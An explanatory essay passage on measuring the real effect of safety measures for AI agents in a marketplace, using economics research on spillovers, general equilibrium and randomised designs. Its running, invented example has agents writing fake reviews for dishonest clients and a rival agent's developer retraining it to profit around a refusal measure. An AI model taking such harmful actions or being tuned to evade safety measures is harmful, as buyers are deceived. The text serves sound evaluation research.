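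Suppose agent A refuses 10 clients who want fake reviews. In the past, when clients left A, 4 in 10 found B and the others gave up. A forecast based on that history gives 6 fewer fake reviews. But the marketplace's search tool learns from the new refusals and starts sending the other 6 clients to C, an agent that had not competed with A before. If C accepts them all, buyers see as many fake reviews as before.

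The algebra shows why this is more than a small correction. With a fixed network W, the effect of changing the list of treated firms from D₀ to D₁ is:

(I − ρW)⁻¹β(D₁ − D₀)

The firms' other characteristics, Xγ, and the unobserved influences, ε, have cancelled out, because the same network multiplies them in both situations. If the treatment changes the network from W₀ to W₁, the effect becomes:

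(I − ρW₁)⁻¹(βD₁ + Xγ + ε) − (I − ρW₀)⁻¹(βD₀ + Xγ + ε)

When links change, behaviour unrelated to the treatment no longer cancels out, because a new link exposes an agent to everything its new partner does. Suppose A starts dealing with C, which takes 100 harmful actions a month, and A picks up a tenth of the harmful actions of any agent it deals with. The new link then adds about 10 harmful actions a month to A's total, offsetting the 10 that the training removed, even if C never responds to A. Because ε is unobserved, even a researcher who knew β, ρ and both networks exactly couldn't calculate the effect.

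New links can also make a measure more effective. Honest agents might stop trading with B once A offers a safer alternative, or the marketplace might cut B off. No one can tell from the old network which of these will happen.

One reply is to treat the links as outcomes and predict who would deal with whom with and without the measure. Menzel notes that Gao did this in 2024 for one method of measuring spatial spillovers. Another is to count harmful actions across the whole marketplace instead of tracing the routes. That total is well defined even if clients move between agents and agents enter or leave. But it depends on where the marketplace ends, because dishonest clients who leave for a different site drop out of the total, just as those who left A dropped out of A's record.

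## How can the effect after adaptation be estimated?

One way to estimate a safety measure's effect after everyone has adapted is to give it to half of the agents in a marketplace, wait six months for clients and developers to respond, and compare the two halves. But, like an A/B test, this comparison misses any response that affects both halves equally.

Suppose every agent takes 20 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks before the test, and the measure on its own prevents 10 of them. Because many agents now refuse obvious requests, dishonest clients learn to disguise what they want, which adds 3 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks for every agent. After six months, the treated agents take 13 harmful actions and the others take 23. The difference is still 10, as it would be if the clients had learned nothing.

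### When every farmer uses the fertiliser

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, show that such a comparison can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In their example, some suppliers of a product become more productive, and buyers want about the same amount of it at any price. Suppose the product is wheat, a new fertiliser raises a farm's harvest by 10%, and the price of wheat falls by roughly 2% for every 1% increase in the total harvest.

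| Farms using the fertiliser | Revenue of a farm that uses it | Revenue of a farm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny share | +10% | No change |
| Half | −0.2% | −9.3% |
| 90% | −7.4% | −15.8% |
| All | −9.1% | – |

In each of the first three rows, a farm with the fertiliser earns 10% more than a farm without it, so every farmer would want to use it. But once they all do, they all earn about 9% less than they did before.

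A larger experiment doesn't solve this. Minton and Mulligan point out that a larger treated group has a larger effect on everyone else in the market. The comparison in the 90% row still favours the fertiliser by 10%.

They relate three quantities. D is the treated participants' change minus the untreated participants' change. T is the treated participants' change compared with a market where nobody has the treatment. E is the change when everyone has it. Then:

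T = λE + (1 − λ)D

In simple cases, λ is the share of participants who are treated. In the marketplace example, D is −10, T is −7 and λ is ½, so E is −4. Treating the other half as well would give clients more reason to disguise their requests, which would add another 3 harmful actions per agent. The formula assumes the response grows in proportion to the number of treated agents, which may be wrong for large changes.

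If only one agent in a thousand has the measure, λ is almost zero, so T almost equals D whatever the value of E. A small trial can therefore be very precise but provide almost no information about the effect of treating everyone.

To measure T, researchers need a comparison group outside the market, which can be harder to find than it seems. Early studies of American cigarette taxes compared states that raised the tax with states that didn't, and found that a $1 tax raised the retail price by about $1. But if manufacturers charge the same wholesale price nationwide, one state's tax can also raise prices in other states. A national $1 tax would then raise prices by more than $1.

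A developer that runs the same AI model everywhere creates a similar problem. Suppose a marketplace operator introduces the safety measure in France and uses Spain for comparison. If B's developer retrains B because of what happened in France, B changes in Spain too.

Sometimes influence weakens with distance, which makes the effect of treating everyone easier to work out. Minton and Mulligan describe sellers arranged in a circle, each of which sets its price partly by its own costs and partly by its two neighbours' prices. Suppose the two parts count equally and the circle is large. If one seller's costs rise by $1, its price rises by about 58 cents and each neighbour's by about 15 cents. If everyone's costs rise by $1, all prices rise by $1, which equals the 58 cents plus the difference of about 42 cents between the single seller's price rise and each neighbour's. Researchers can therefore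 predict the effect of treating every seller by treating just one, but only if they know how strongly sellers respond to each other. Estimates of that strength can be badly wrong, as in Maté's simulation, where the estimates of ρ were about 75% too high.

### Randomising twice

Economists in France also randomised twice, like the researchers in Kenya, so they relied less on such assumptions. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, studied job counselling for young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. Private agencies provided the counselling and earned most of their fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

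Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the share of eligible job seekers in each market who would be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which job seekers would receive the offer. Earlier studies had compared places with different programme participation rates, but those places might also have differed in other ways.

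J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, published a summary with the eight-month results. A stable job here is one with a contract of at least six months.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of having a stable job |
|---|---|
| People offered counselling and other job seekers in the same markets | +2.5 points |
| Job seekers without an offer in those markets and job seekers in markets with no programme | −2.1 points |
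| People offered counselling and job seekers in markets with no programme | About +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the gap in the top row, which makes the programme look like a success. Most of that gap exists because the programme made the comparison group do worse. The remaining 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. After twelve months, the whole gap had disappeared.

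The people who used the counselling gained more than the average of 0.4 points. Only 35% of those offered it enrolled, so if the offer helped nobody else, the 2.5 points correspond to about 7.1 points for each person who enrolled. If everyone in the market also lost 2.1 points to the extra competition, those who enrolled had a net gain of about 5 points, while those who turned the offer down lost 2.1 points.

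The same figures imply a slightly negative system effect. In a market where half of the eligible job seekers had an offer, those with an offer gained 0.4 points and the rest lost 2.1, for an average loss of about 0.85 points. Counselling probably didn't destroy jobs, and the estimates are too rough to distinguish such a small loss from no effect. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists usually apply.

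If counselled job seekers took jobs that others would have had, the others' losses should have been larger where more people were counselled. Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect such a pattern, possibly because they had too little data. They did find larger losses where jobs were scarce. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive markets, job seekers who weren't offered counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than those in markets with no programme.

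The experiment also had no data on older or less educated people who might have wanted the same jobs. If they lost out too, the full system effect was worse than these figures show. Displacement isn't inevitable, though. Crépon and colleagues cite Pallais's study of an online marketplace for workers, which found little evidence of it.

### Markets made of AI agents

A tester can use the French design on AI agents by making many copies of a simulated marketplace and varying the share of agents treated across them. The table gives invented results for copies with 20 agents. Each row averages many copies, and harmful actions are counted per month.

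| Treated agents | Harmful actions per treated agent | Harmful actions per untreated agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 400 |
| 5 | 8 | 23 | 385 |
| 10 | 8 | 28 | 360 |
| 15 | 9 | 40 | 335 |
| 20 | 12 | – | 240 |

As more agents refuse dishonest clients, those clients move to the remaining agents. With 15 agents treated, untreated agents take an average of 31 more harmful actions than treated ones, although no agent took more than 20 before the measure. When all 20 agents have the measure, some clients get through with better disguises and others give up. Treating the first 15 agents prevents 65 harmful actions, and treating the last 5 prevents another 95. Tests on only a small share of agents would therefore greatly underestimate what a universal requirement could achieve.

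A regulator would compare the top and bottom rows, while A's developer would want copies in which A alone has the measure.

The sample size in such an experiment is the number of copies. Agents in the same copy affect one another, so if 20 agents all end up writing fake reviews, the cause may be a single chance event early on. Running a million tasks in each of five copies would measure very precisely what happened in those five, but it would provide little evidence of how much the next five might differ.

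### Small random changes in a single market

Sometimes there is only one market, and nobody can copy it. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Kuang and Wager, 2025) provides a way to estimate spillovers in this case, as long as they all pass through prices the researcher can observe.

Their example is a programme that paid cash to poor families in the Philippines. An earlier experiment by Filmer and colleagues found that the payments improved the health of children in those families. But the families also bought more eggs, which raised the price in remote villages, and children whose families didn't qualify ate less protein.

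Munro and colleagues split the average effect of slightly widening such a programme into a direct effect at current prices and an indirect effect through prices. The indirect effect is the product of three numbers:

extra demand caused by the payment × price rise per unit of extra demand × change in health per unit of price

Suppose the payment makes each person want 2 more eggs a week at the current price. Suppose a 1-peso price rise would close a gap of 4 eggs per person a week, because people would buy fewer eggs and farmers would sell more. Paying everyone then raises the price by half a peso. If each extra peso lowers children's health score by 0.2, the spillover is −0.1.

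An ordinary randomised trial in one village gives the direct effect and the extra demand. To get the other two numbers, the researchers add a small random discount or surcharge, perhaps 1% or 2%, to the price each buyer or seller faces. They then compare people who face slightly different prices to see how prices affect purchases, sales and health. The discounts and surcharges roughly cancel out, so the market as a whole barely changes.

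Munro and colleagues tested this on simulated villages that matched the Philippine data. The direct effect on children's height for their age was 0.317 standard deviations and the indirect effect was −0.132, for a total of 0.185. An ordinary trial would have overstated the benefit by about 70%. The estimates were right on average, but in a single experiment with 2,000 households, the margin of error for the indirect effect was about 0.16, which is larger than the effect itself.

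The method measures the effect of treating slightly more people. Munro and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot use data from one market to estimate the difference between treating everyone and treating nobody, because that difference involves prices far from any that the experiment produced. The method also requires a market so large that no participant can noticeably move the price alone.

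Among AI agents that trade, the price could be an actual price. For A's safety measure, the number of dishonest requests that reach each agent is a better candidate, because it changes when A turns clients away. A tester could send a few extra requests to randomly chosen agents and count how many they accept, while making sure that the fake reviews never reach buyers. If agents without the measure accept 6 in 10, and refused clients try one other agent before giving up, every 10 refusals by A lead to about 6 harmful actions by other agents. The marketplace could also randomly vary how high each agent appears in search results.

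These substitutes would miss a lot. If agents pass each other advice on avoiding detection, a single number can't summarize what they have learned. A few companies may also run most of the agents, so one company's decision could change the whole market. Small random changes also can't show how developers adapt, because B's developer looks at B's total sales, and extra requests to some copies of B would hardly be noticeable there. The method therefore mostly measures how agents react under their present policies.

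When software decides who deals with whom, a tester can rerun it. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, does this for auctions and for systems that match people to places, by running a slightly altered version of the allocation rule on data from one market. The operator of A's marketplace could likewise rerun its search tool to see where it would send refused clients, but this would not show whether the agents they reach would accept them.

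### What one experiment can never reveal

Menzel asks what researchers can learn from a single network without assuming they know how influence spreads through it. The contingent average exposure effect is how much an agent's outcome would change, on average, if its own treatment or the share of its neighbours who have the treatment changed, while everyone further away kept the treatment they got in the experiment. The change is made for one agent at a time, and the average is taken over all agents. "Exposure" means the treatment in and around an agent, and the effect is "contingent" because it depends on who else received the treatment in that particular experiment.

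Researchers can't make all these changes, but random assignment lets them estimate the average. For the effect of an agent's own treatment, Menzel uses:

estimate = average of [D × Y / p − (1 − D) × Y / (1 − p)]

D is 1 if the agent has the treatment and 0 if it doesn't, Y is its outcome, and p is the probability of treatment. If p is ¼, each treated agent counts four times, so the treated quarter represents the whole population.

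The same weighting can account for whether an agent's neighbours have the measure, within limits. If an agent has two neighbours and each has a ¼ chance of getting the measure, both will get it 1 time in 16, so an agent whose two neighbours both have it counts 16 times. With ten neighbours, the chance that all of them get it is less than one in a million. In a marketplace where everyone deals with everyone, about a quarter of almost every agent's neighbours will have the measure. The experiment then contains no agents whose neighbours mostly have it, so weighting cannot estimate the outcomes for such agents.

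Weighting also can't help with an influence that has only one value for the whole market, such as whether the unknown first carrier in Menzel's disease example gets a working vaccine. Researchers can be sure of vaccinating that person only by vaccinating everyone, and then they may never find out how far the disease would have spread.

A marketplace can have the same problem. Suppose the operator bans dishonest sellers only when complaints are above a certain level. If the safety measure brings complaints below that level, the bans stop for treated and untreated agents alike. All the data then come from a market without bans, so adding more agents or tasks won't show what would have happened with bans. Running the same marketplace again with fewer treated agents could show this.

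### Running the whole system again

A tester with copies of all the agents can rerun the system they belong to, which nobody can do with the French labour market. A test of A's safety measure could go as follows.

1. Decide what belongs to the system: the agents, clients, tools and marketplace rules, and whether new agents may enter.
2. Save a common starting state, which includes each agent's model, instructions and memory as well as unfinished orders, messages and account balances. Wait for delayed actions to finish first, since Casheekar and Tangirala found that one run's leftover changes can spoil the next.
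3. Make many copies of the system, isolate them from one another, and choose at random the copies in which A gets the measure. To study a wider requirement, treat larger shares of the agents in further copies.
4. Let the other agents adapt for a stated period and with a stated budget. For example, B's developer, or someone playing that part, may rewrite B's instructions every week and retrain B once a month with a fixed amount of computing power.
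5. Count the harmful actions by A and by all agents at several dates chosen in advance, such as 1, 4, 12 and 26 simulated weeks after the start.

The own effect in a given week is A's average number of harmful actions in the copies with the measure minus the average in the copies without it. The system effect is the same difference for all agents together.

B must be free to adapt in both sets of copies. Its developer would probably have improved B over six months anyway, and some of those improvements might have increased harm. If B stayed frozen in the copies without the measure, the tester would wrongly attribute that extra harm to the measure.

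The French economists could make their markets similar only by sorting them into groups. Copies of an AI system start out identical, so any later difference between the two sets of copies comes from the measure or from chance. The tester can also run mutually exclusive scenarios, such as one where every agent has the measure and one where none does. Menzel's single experiment doesn't allow this comparison.

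Copies can also show how much of an effect comes from one system's adaptation. Suppose the measure reduces harmful actions across the marketplace by 4 a week in copies where B's policy stays fixed, but increases them by 5 a week in copies where B's developer may retrain B. B's adaptation then adds 9 harmful actions a week. A developer who knew this might look for a version of the measure that gives B's developer less to gain from retraining.

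### Cost, missing agents and assumed learning

Identical copies soon diverge, because language models choose their words partly at random and one early sale can change many later ones. Suppose the weekly total of harmful actions has a standard deviation of 20 across copies, and the measure reduces the average by 10. By the usual formula, the tester needs about 63 copies with the measure and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If B's developer retrains B every month for six months in each copy, the test takes 756 rounds of training. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many copies.

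A tester can save money by letting B's developer rewrite instructions but not retrain the model, or by using smaller models. But both choices change how B adapts, so the results may differ from those of the more expensive experiment.

A's developer also has to use a stand-in for B. It may be able to pay for access to the model that B runs on, but it can't see B's private instructions, the data B's developer would train it on, or the sales figures that would prompt B's developer to act. The results therefore describe a marketplace with the stand-in rather than B. A marketplace operator or regulator might do better by asking each company for a sealed copy of its agent, which others could run but not inspect. The companies would also have to say how they would respond to various results, and they might not know or might not be truthful. Agents that don't exist yet can't be included.

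The estimate also depends on the learning process the tester chooses. The measure might appear to reduce harm if B's developer can retrain B only once, but ten rounds of retraining might be enough to find a profitable way around it. The tester should repeat the experiment with several retraining budgets and several kinds of developer, including one who cares only about sales and one who copies whatever A does. If harm falls in every version, the exact assumptions matter less. If it falls in some and rises in others, the tester has at least learned which fact about B's developer determines whether the measure reduces harm.

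Events after release can then narrow the possibilities. Suppose the copies with a sales-driven developer predict that B will take on most of the clients A refuses within a month, and the copies with an imitating developer predict that B will start to refuse them too. The marketplace operator can check after four weeks which is happening, long before the full effect arrives, and give more weight to the copies that predicted it.
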